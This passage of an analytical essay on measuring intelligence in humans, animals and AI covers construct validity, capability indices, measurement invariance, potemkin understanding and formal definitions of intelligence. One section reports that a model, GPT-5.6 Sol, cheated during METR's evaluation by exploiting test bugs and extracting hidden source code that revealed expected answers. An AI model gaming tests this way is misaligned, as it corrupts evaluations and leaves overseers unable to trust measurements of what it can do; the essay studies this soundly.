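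Psychologists call this result factor-score indeterminacy. It is about as close as the theory of testing comes to the strong conclusion that observers record only appearances. The indeterminacy shrinks considerably as the number of tests grows. With thirty tests of the same quality, any two versions of g that fit must correlate at 0.94 or higher. A tester can therefore estimate individual scores quite well, if the model is right and she can find enough tests that share nothing except g.

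### Does the ability have to exist?

Psychologists call a quantity such as intelligence or shyness a *construct*. Nobody observes it directly, but it helps explain what people do. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures its intended construct. In their classic 1955 account, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a theory should connect the construct to many things people can observe. Scores on a test of mathematical ability, for example, should predict later marks in mathematics, agree with scores on other such tests and correlate only weakly with handwriting. If the predictions fail, either the test or the theory is wrong.

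In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) argues that tests of AI systems should meet the same standard. He stresses prediction, because people test a system to find out how it will behave when they use it. He also warns that showing a test is valid for one group does not show that it is valid for another. A dog, for example, would score nothing on a written intelligence test, partly because it cannot read.

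Denny Borsboom and colleagues (2004) thought Cronbach and Meehl had made validity too complicated, and argued that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. On this view, successful predictions may be evidence that a test is valid, but they don't make it valid.

The two accounts differ on Thomson's imaginary people. The total of their elements would predict school marks, exam results and scores on new tests, so it would do well by Cronbach and Meehl's standard. A test of that total would probably not be valid by Borsboom and colleagues' standard, because the elements cause the scores and the total is only a sum we calculate from them.

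A summary can be a measurement. The temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of billions of molecules, and a thermometer responds to that average no matter which molecules happen to be fast. But two of Thomson's people with the same total can have very different elements, and one may do well on the first test and badly on the second. The total is good enough to predict average performance over many tasks, but it leaves out most of what matters to a teacher who wants to know what to teach or an engineer who wants to repair a weakness.

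*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) traces the debate about general intelligence back to Spearman and Thomson. It recommends that people who test AI models stop assuming that intelligence is a real property and instead measure *generality*, meaning how well a model performs across a wide range of tasks. Part of its evidence is that a model's rank on the ARC puzzles often differs from its rank on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since users may prefer answers for their style. But the paper is right that one can measure average performance without deciding what causes it.

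Generality has conventions too. Someone has to choose the range of tasks and say how difficult each one is. Dhar and colleagues' formula also has an odd consequence. It defines generality as 1 divided by the spread S of a model's successes over difficulty, where

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh.

Here ψ(h) is the model's success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of its successes. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1, another solves every task up to difficulty 4, and neither solves anything harder. S² is 1/12 for the first and 64/12 for the second, so the weaker model scores as eight times more general. The formula measures how sharply a model's successes stop as tasks get harder, and how difficult a task the model can solve must be measured separately.

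### Ability profiles with known answers

If several abilities contribute to a score, a tester can try to measure each separately. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) did this for simulated agents that search for rewards in a three-dimensional world. An agent that fails to find a reward behind a wall may not understand that hidden objects still exist, may have forgotten where the reward was, or may be unable to steer around the wall. If it does well on other tasks that need memory and steering, the first explanation becomes more likely.

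They turned this reasoning into a statistical model. For each task they recorded the demands, such as how far away the reward was and how long it stayed hidden. The chance of meeting one demand depends on ability minus demand, much as in the Rasch model. Where a task requires two abilities and neither can make up for the other, the model multiplies the chances, so an agent with a 90% chance of seeing the reward and a 50% chance of reaching it succeeds 45% of the time. They then used a computer to estimate the abilities that would best explain an agent's results.

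This has two advantages over the usual methods. Burden and colleagues point out that ordinary estimates depend on which other systems took the test, whereas their method can describe an agent on its own. Some of the abilities also have natural units. An agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres would nearly always reach rewards much closer than that and nearly always miss those much further away.

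In a first trial, they analysed 68 competition entries on 69 tasks. Two agents had similar success rates, 30% and 28%, but the method estimated that one was better at navigation (0.71 against 0.39) and had a strong bias towards turning right. The uncertainties were 0.50 and 0.33, so the difference in navigation could easily be due to chance, and 69 tasks do not seem to be enough to tell such agents apart.

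Nobody knew the true abilities of these agents, so for a second trial Burden and colleagues split into two teams. One team invented 30 artificial agents, chose their abilities, and generated their results on 2,188 tasks about hidden objects. The other team had to describe the agents from the results alone. Regnault could not test thermometers this way, because he could not set a bath of water to a known temperature without using a thermometer.

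The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did best with those that understood hidden objects but had a particular weakness, such as falling into lava. Estimates of how well an agent understood hidden objects were typically off by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. This error fell to 0.13 for the 13 agents that the first team had built using only features included in the statistical model. One of the other agents could find hidden objects only when they were under cups. The model could not represent this. It rated the agent as not understanding hidden objects and also as bad with platforms, because the cup tasks were the only hidden-object tasks without platforms.

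The method failed completely with two agents that the first team called fraudsters. They followed a simple rule of going to where they had last seen the reward, without keeping track of hidden objects. They succeeded in 99% and 94% of the tasks, so their estimated understanding of hidden objects was excellent. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks could have exposed them, because in those tasks the rule led straight into lava. Failing so few tasks hardly affected the estimates. Burden and colleagues suggest giving such tasks more weight, which would help, but only if somebody has already thought of the rival explanation and included tasks that test it.

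### One scale for all AI models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a single measure of general ability for language models, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. If α is 1, this is the Rasch model with a whole benchmark in place of a single question.

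The index is useful because most benchmarks distinguish between models for only a few years. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 92% on the school problems of GSM8k but only 1% on a practice version of the AIME. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 91% on that practice test and 27% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. No single benchmark measures the whole range of ability, but Epoch can link two benchmarks by comparing the scores of models that took both, which shows how much harder one is than the other. Examiners do something similar when candidates take different tests. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a standard reference work, lists designs in which two groups' tests share a set of anchor questions.

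Epoch makes fairly modest claims for these scores. It set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. It calls a score on its own meaningless, and warns that a specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field. A model's score can also change when results for other models are added, and may be too high if its developer trained it for particular benchmarks. Two models with almost the same score can still differ widely on a single benchmark. In Epoch's data, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and InternLM-20B score 113.6 and 113.0 on the index, but 84% and 63% on GSM8k.

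Epoch claims that, in theory, a rise of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This depends on the shape of the formula, just as Clara's distance from David depended on whether we used θ or e^θ. Epoch also noted that, when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the *time horizon*. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses this term for the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. If that relation holds, a steady rise of 15 points a year on a graph of the index is an eightfold rise each year on a graph of the time horizon. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the two graphs are the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither really measures ability. The first claim seems right, but the second goes too far, because changing the axis does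 not affect the order of the models or the scores the index predicts for them, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong.

Ranking models by ability needs some justification. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that numbers can represent "at least as capable as" only if the relation obeys certain rules. One is that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. This rule can fail if we call one model better than another when it wins on most benchmarks. Three benchmarks might rank three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B on two of them, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no numbers can represent the result. Epoch's formula always produces an order, even in a case like this, where the order would come from the formula rather than the models.

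Most benchmark results rise together, which makes a single scale more reasonable. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suggests that this happens because large models tend to do better than small ones at nearly everything, so a general factor extracted from their scores may mostly reflect their size. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, reading and running speed would correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Kearns therefore assumes that size influences a model's abilities, and that those abilities, plus some error, determine its scores. Kearns reports that this makes the abilities easier to interpret and improves predictions for benchmarks left out of the analysis.

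Epoch describes its index both as capturing a broad underlying capability and as summarising performance across benchmarks. These descriptions correspond to the two sides of the dispute over Thomson's total. The calculation requires only the second, because it would give the same numbers even if models were improving at many separate skills for separate reasons.

### What counts as a success

Every method so far starts from a record of successes and failures, and somebody has to decide which attempts count as successes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The calculation resembles the Rasch model, with a task's difficulty measured by how long it takes people. The time horizon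 is the task length at which the AI's ability equals the difficulty.

Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with these attempts:

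| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The largest value is about 24 times the smallest, or more than four and a half doublings. At Epoch's rough rate of 5 points per doubling, that would be about 23 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

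The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 40% if the tester leaves those tasks out. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved any of the five honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for all of them. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on these five as on the rest, which is unlikely if it cheats mostly when a task is too hard. It also discards data, and in METR's case it left no results for several of the most informative long tasks.

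No statistical method can recover what Sol would have done without the loopholes. METR could find out by closing them and running the tasks again, though a model that is good at finding loopholes may find new ones. Whether to count cheating as a success also depends on what the tester wants to measure. Someone worried about break-ins would give Sol credit for extracting the source code, while an employer who wants working software would not.

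METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. Like Regnault, it compared an erratic instrument with others. This helps only if the others do not share the fault, and a model that exploits loopholes in METR's tasks may also exploit loopholes in other benchmarks.

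## Comparing minds of different kinds

Epoch's index compares language models with one another, and an IQ test compares people. Putting a person, a crow and a language model on one scale is harder, because the same score may mean something different for each. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Position* with a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

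### When the same score means the same ability

Suppose a test has ten questions about the meanings of rare words and ten that ask how often a letter occurs in a common word. A person who reads little gets all the letter questions right and all the vocabulary questions wrong, while a language model does the reverse. Both score 10 out of 20, though they have no correct answers in common. If the examiner replaces five of the letter questions with five more about rare words, the model scores 15 and the person scores 5.

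Comparisons between models have the same problem. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a popular benchmark of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. A model that gets 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right would score 84% on the two subjects together, while a model with the opposite strengths would score 56%.

A test has *measurement invariance* if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

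F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

Here X stands for the answers, F for their probability distribution, ξ for the ability, y for a particular level of it, and g for the group, person or machine. Once an examiner knows a test-taker's ability, learning the group should not help her predict the answers.

The Rasch model shows how badly the test of words and letters fails. It assumes that the difference between a test-taker's log-odds on two questions doesn't depend on ability, so the gap in difficulty must be the same for everybody. Suppose a person has a 95% chance on a letter question and a 20% chance on a rare word. The letter question is then 4.3 log-odds units easier for her. If a language model has a 30% chance on the letter question and a 95% chance on the rare word, the letter question is 3.8 units harder for it, so no single pair of difficulties fits both test-takers.

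Personality tests are the most closely studied way of comparing language models with people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the loadings, which measure how strongly each question reflects a trait, differed substantially between models and people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a more basic failure from earlier research, in which models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite.

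A model that gave the same answer to every question could appear to have an ordinary personality. Suppose it gives 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet". The examiner reverses the second score, so 4 becomes 2, and the average is 3. In one reference sample, the human averages for the five main traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66.

That trick would not work on a mathematics test, where giving the same answer to every question earns a low mark. But people and models also find different problems hard. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) compared an early ChatGPT with physics students. Their average scores were similar on six of the test's seven learning objectives but often differed sharply on single questions, some of which ChatGPT got nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible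 Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that neither using smaller models nor making answers more random brought responses close enough to the human pattern.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) takes the opposite view, that a common scale is possible because people's and machines' errors are correlated, given a good measure of difficulty. *RIDE* (2025) provides some support for this. Models' accuracy on mathematics problems had a correlation of about −0.5 with human ratings of difficulty, so problems that were harder for people tended to be harder for models, with many exceptions. A statistical estimate of the problems' difficulty for models had a weaker correlation with the human ratings, 0.34. A correlation of this size allows rough predictions about averages over many problems, but it doesn't justify treating a student and a model as equally able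 because both score 70%.

An examiner could keep only the questions that work the same way in both groups, but the more she drops, the less the test covers. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) gave models a standard adult IQ test but had to leave out the parts that require hand movements, so it could not calculate a score for processing speed. Psychologists then compared the remaining answers with human norms. The resulting percentile is the rank a person would have earned with those answers, but it does not show that the model has that person's abilities.

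Invariance matters less to an employer who only wants to know whether a person or a model will translate more of next week's letters correctly, because she can give both a random sample of letters and count the correct translations. It matters when she wants to infer an ability behind the score, or success at some other task. Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to make such inferences about a machine from a human test. This seems too strong, since they show that the inference needs evidence that testers rarely provide, and they admit that nobody can prove that models lack a personality.

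### Potemkin understanding

A teacher can test whether a pupil understands a concept with a handful of questions, although there are endless ways to misunderstand it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand it in only a few of those ways. Suppose people have just three ideas of a haiku. Some correctly think it has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and some think any three-line poem is a haiku. The teacher then only needs to ask whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, because only pupils with the right idea will say no.

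Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a *keystone*. They describe someone's idea of a concept as a function f, which labels every possible example as right or wrong. Let f* be the correct function and F_h the set of functions that people actually have. A keystone S is a smallest set of questions such that

if f is in F_h and f agrees with f* on all of S, then f = f*.

A model's idea of a haiku might lie outside F_h. For example, the model might reject every poem that contains the word "moon", and answer the teacher's question correctly because her poem happened to contain that word. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

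To find out how often models can define a concept but fail to apply it, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, produce one, or edit a text so that the text became or stopped being an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that the word did not rhyme.

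After a correct definition, the failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing them and editing. The first rate is scaled so that 1 means no better than guessing. Guessing gets half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, so 0.55 means wrong answers about 27.5% of the time.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and criticises the study for having no human baseline. The objection is serious because, if many people can define the sunk cost fallacy but fail to spot it in a friend's story, a correct definition does not guarantee understanding even in people, and a model that fails in the same way is failing as people do. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but these do not establish how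 often people make similar mistakes. Asking students to define the same 32 concepts and complete the follow-up tasks would largely settle the question.

Another criticism in the post is that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, so the post halves all three. But the study mentions doubling only for the task of recognising examples, so the post's figure of 20% for the other two tasks is probably too low.

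Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the first objection. They simulated longer keystones, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and found that this improved later performance only modestly. But their standard for understanding was strict. If understanding requires ten further correct answers, even someone who knows the subject well will often miss one.

In another of their experiments, models produced an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, said whether the example fit the concept. On a scale from 0 (always consistent) to 1 (no better than chance), GPT-4o scored 0.64 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. A model that contradicts itself as often as GPT-4o did does not have the single function f that their framework assumes. It is more like a pupil who knows the rule but often makes mistakes than one who has learnt a strange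 rule, and the two need different tests.

Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones for people are valid for models if models have exactly the same set of possible interpretations as people. But under their framework, it would be enough if no model could pass the keystone while misunderstanding the concept. An examiner who knew how models go wrong could therefore write keystones for them. She would have to keep checking, because new models may go wrong in new ways. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its rates are weak evidence about current ones.

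### Judging machines by human habits

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two errors that deny a machine credit because it is unlike a person. *Auxiliary oversight* means treating a failure as proof that an ability is missing when a feature of the test caused the failure. *Mechanistic chauvinism* means dismissing a success because the machine used an unfamiliar method. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers separate competence from performance more readily when a model succeeds than when it fails.

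A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to identify the first error. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed average human performance on puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before but the GPT models did much worse, so Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to make analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which those models did badly unless they could run a program. People also have to track positions, but they can look back at the alphabet.

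As a further control, the examiner could ask a model which letter follows k in the shuffled alphabet, with no analogy involved. Frequent errors would support Webb and colleagues, while a model that nearly always answers correctly but still fails the analogies would support Lewis and Mitchell.

Too little computation can also make a model fail. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that processes its input repeatedly before answering. It read a sentence about someone who had to buy larger jars because something was too big, and had to decide whether that was the jars or the glow sticks meant to go inside them. It favoured the jars after a few rounds of processing and the glow sticks, the correct answer, after more rounds. An observer who stopped it early would have missed this ability.

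Unequal preparation can distort a comparison in the same way. Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested people and models on nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", in which each verb has to agree with the right noun. People did better on the difficult ones. But Andrew Lampinen (2023) noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

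The examples probably just clarified the task, since a few examples could not have taught the models English grammar. Lampinen's demand for equal instructions and practice seems right, and it is easy to meet. But it equalises only the test conditions, not prior experience. A language model has read far more sentences than anyone could in a lifetime, and a person has spent years talking to people who correct her.

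The charge of mechanistic chauvinism is also partly fair. A network that adds correctly by a general method can add, even if no person would use that method. An unfamiliar method is still a reason to test more widely, because it may fail where nobody would think to test a person.

### Controls from research on babies and animals

Psychologists who study babies and animals cannot assume that their subjects think as adults do. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell proposes that people who test AI should borrow these psychologists' methods. She recommends looking for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour, as the investigators of Clever Hans did, and designing a control for each. She also recommends varying the questions, studying the mistakes and publishing negative results.

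One of her examples is a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill. A second puppet pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper, which suggested that they preferred kind behaviour. In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, which it reached only with the helper. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, the babies' choices followed the bouncing, and when it bounced in both places, they chose the two puppets equally often. The first team replied that changes to the scene might have hidden the climber's goal. A 2024 repetition of the experiment in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

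Mitchell's own group tested the same suspicion on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids, each with a transformed version, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The group asked for the rule as well as the answer. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for o3 and two other reasoning models. The models received the colours as numbers, and one of Gemini's rules relied on arithmetic with those numbers, even though their values have no meaning in the puzzle.

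Two solvers with the same score could perform differently on the next set of puzzles. Mitchell also found that some models, when working from images, stated the right rule but failed to apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid.

Stated rules are weak evidence about how a solver worked, since a person or a model can make one up afterwards. Mitchell's group found that the models' rules nearly always matched the grids they produced, which helps but does not rule out that the rules were made up afterwards. A more practical difficulty is that developers replace their models within months, while the argument about the puppets took seventeen years.

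### Two attempts at a neutral measure

Controls reduce particular unfairnesses, one at a time. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) tried to avoid unfairness altogether with a definition that mentions neither people nor brains. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the formula that Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras started from is theirs:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

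V is the total reward the agent π can expect in the environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter treat the agent purely as a rule for choosing its next action from everything that has happened so far, and they include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

The length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language. Suppose a maze takes 10 bits to describe in one language and chess takes 13. The maze then has eight times the weight of chess, so an agent that is perfect at the maze and hopeless at chess scores higher than an agent with the opposite skills. In a language with built-in commands for chess, chess might have the shorter description, which would reverse the ranking.

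Mathematicians often ignore this dependence on the choice of language, because a short translation program can turn one language into another and add only a fixed number of bits. But a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that always does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as possible. A sensible choice of language would avoid such results, but nobody has found an agreed, neutral way to choose one.

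Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. To know that a program is the shortest for some environment, one has to rule out every shorter program. Some of these never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs. Legg and Joel Veness (2011) therefore estimated the score by testing agents in environments generated from random programs in a very simple language.

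The formula also assumes that the agent pursues the reward, and a crow does not care about a number on a screen. A tester could reward it with food, but its score would then depend on how hungry it was, as the maze scores of Tolman and Honzik's rats depended on food. Block's lookup machine, if someone could build it, would get the same score as an intelligent agent that behaved identically.

François Chollet's definition, from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), was meant to separate such cases. Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can buy it with programming or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights and an average over possible courses of training, his formula is

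intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

*Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and *experience* is the relevant information it received while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the task requires the system to go beyond both.

Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new board game, with a skill of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. One started with priors of 0.1 and needed 0.1 of experience, so her score is (1 × 0.5)/(0.1 + 0.1), or 2.5. The other started with priors of 0.3 and needed 0.7 of experience, so his score is 0.5. An observer who saw only their finished play could not tell them apart. Block's machine would score zero, because its list already contains every reply and it never has to generalise.

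Measuring priors and experience is the hard part. Chollet's exact definitions also use the length of shortest programs, so they cannot be calculated. In practice, a tester would have to estimate how much the crow inherited, how much the person learned at school and which of the model's training texts are relevant. ARC avoids this by using puzzles meant to require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is and how to count a few. Little knowledge is therefore needed, but a developer can still use any number of similar puzzles for practice. In late 2024 a version of o3 scored 87.5% on one set, and newer models have scored above 97%. On Chollet's definition, these scores measure skill, and nobody can infer intelligence from them without knowing how much practice produced them.

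Legg and Hutter's measure is based on what an agent can achieve, and Chollet's on how efficiently it learns. A doctor with thirty years' experience may diagnose a rare disease that a gifted student would miss, so a patient would care more about the first measure, while a hospital choosing whom to train would care more about the second. A tester can approximate Chollet's measure by watching someone learn from the first attempt, rather than seeing only the finished performance, but she still has to estimate what the learner already knew.

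### Does intelligence lie in the observer?

If every neutral measure requires a choice, perhaps intelligence depends on who makes the choice. Turing suggested something like this in his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery". He wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. Someone who can predict an object's behaviour, or sees no plan in it, is not tempted to call it intelligent. So one person may consider a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not.

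Turing described an early version of his imitation game. A poor chess player plays either another poor player or a "paper machine", which is a person following written instructions for choosing moves. Turing thought the player might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he had, and said he had tried a version of the experiment himself.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot takes these passages to mean that Turing thought of intelligence as a *response-dependent* property. Colour is such a property on some accounts, where a tomato is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. On her reading, a machine is intelligent if, in the actual world, it would appear intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. Block's lookup machine is not a counterexample, because it could not exist in the actual world.

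In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam argue that intelligence is a label for a jumble of separate traits that helped our ancestors survive, and that people apply it when they see a problem solved in a way they did not expect. Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence to a rainbow, which a person sees only from the right position. For example, California ground squirrels strike people as clever when they chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur to disguise their scent, but as stupid when they freeze in front of cars, although freezing also helps them hide from predators.

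But observers can be wrong. If being intelligent meant only appearing intelligent to somebody, Hans would have been good at arithmetic until 1907. Nobody could mistakenly credit an animal with intelligence, much as nobody could overlook a capacity on the Megarian view. Desmond and Haslam write that people are prone to "false positives", which makes sense only if there is something to be wrong about. They also describe *Portia* spiders, which can plan a route to their prey and follow it when the prey is out of sight, and remark that discovering this did not change what the spiders had been doing all along.

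Proudfoot's version accounts for error better, because a judgement made in poor conditions can be mistaken, as when a white wall looks pink under a red lamp. This raises the question of what makes some conditions better than others. Pfungst's blinkers improved the conditions because they helped distinguish a horse that calculates from one that watches people, which is a difference in the horse. So choosing good conditions already relies on abilities that do not depend on the observer.

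A more moderate view is not open to this objection. People may decide which abilities count as intelligence and how much weight each should get, but their decision does not affect whether a spider can plan a route. Similarly, gardeners' preferences determine whether a plant is a weed, but not whether it is a dandelion. This view fits Desmond and Haslam's evidence and requires them to give up only the suggestion that there is nothing independent to measure.

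Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, puts the observer into the definition itself. Agent B talks to a partner that is equally likely to be another copy of B or agent A pretending to be B, and then guesses which it was. A counts as at least as intelligent as B, written A ≥ B, if

B's chance of guessing correctly ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is a small allowance. The idea is that if A can pass for B, it can do whatever B does, at least as far as B can judge. No list of questions can leak, because B invents its own.

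Mitropolsky claims that this game makes any two agents comparable, but that does not seem right. If one person speaks only Finnish and another only Basque, each can expose the other with a single question, so neither ranks at least as high as the other. An agent that is bad at the game also ranks too low. A brilliant mathematician who always guessed at random would be right half the time against every partner, so a pocket calculator would count as at least as intelligent.

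### Must a tester resemble what it tests?

Mitropolsky's observers judge how well others imitate them. *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025), a preprint not peer-reviewed when it appeared, argues for a more general limit. It claims that a tester can rank another learner's intelligence both accurately and efficiently only if the two are cognitively close. Otherwise, the tester has to sample the learner's whole environment and the learner's responses afresh. The preprint adds that people may become less able to evaluate AI systems as those systems sense the world in increasingly different ways.

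The claim is plausible for short exams. A keystone of one or two questions works because the teacher knows how pupils go wrong, and she knows this partly because they are like her. The preprint's argument also depends on defining intelligence as the generality of knowledge, where generality means that success is spread evenly over everything the learner can sense. Someone who defines intelligence differently need not accept the conclusion.

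A tester does not need to resemble a learner to measure its average success. A customs officer cannot smell drugs in a suitcase, but she can hide packets in fifty of a hundred suitcases and count how often a dog finds them. If a tester can draw 300 tasks at random and recognise success, she can estimate the average success rate to within about six percentage points, whatever kind of mind is solving them. Measuring how evenly the learner succeeds across different kinds of task takes many more trials. If there are a thousand kinds, 300 trials leave at least 700 untested, and the tester would need some theory of the learner to guess how it does on those.

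The observer must also be able to recognise success. Being similar to the subject often helps with this, but it is not always necessary. The officer knows where she put the packets, and a computer can check a formal proof that no person could have found. There is no such check for whale song, so a biologist has to work out what a song was for before she can tell whether another whale has understood it.

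## Whether looking inside settles the question

Step 3 of the argument is the claim that an outside observer can see only actions and results. Brain scans make this doubtful for people, since Owen's group could detect that a patient who did not move was imagining tennis. For an AI model, step 3 is false whenever the observer has a copy of the model, because she can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, change any of them and run it again. Two publications from 2026 took nearly opposite sides on how much this matters.

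### Is performance enough?

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Going by the quotations in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and the summary that Johnson wrote for the university, their argument runs roughly as follows:

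1. General intelligence is competence across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with some depth in each. It requires neither perfection nor a human way of working.
2. People attribute it to one another on the basis of behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
3. The same standard should apply to machines.
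4. The best language models meet it.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the fourth premise into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, and Johnson mentions that other researchers at the university had found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in a Turing test. The next tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues claim only the first two tiers for the models. Bergen concedes that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged", but they don't think such an account is needed before attributing intelligence to the models.

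In a comment on the Daily Nous page, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the step from people to machines, much as Konigsberg objects to Turing's. He argues that we know more about a person than her behaviour. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learnt that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) extends the point to tests borrowed from psychology. These tests work even for crows, partly because evolution and the study of brains suggest that a crow's behaviour has causes something like ours.

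This is a good answer to the second and third premises, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. It removes one reason for the inference, but the performance might be strong enough evidence without it. An observer who is still suspicious doesn't have to give up on the question, because they can examine the system more closely.

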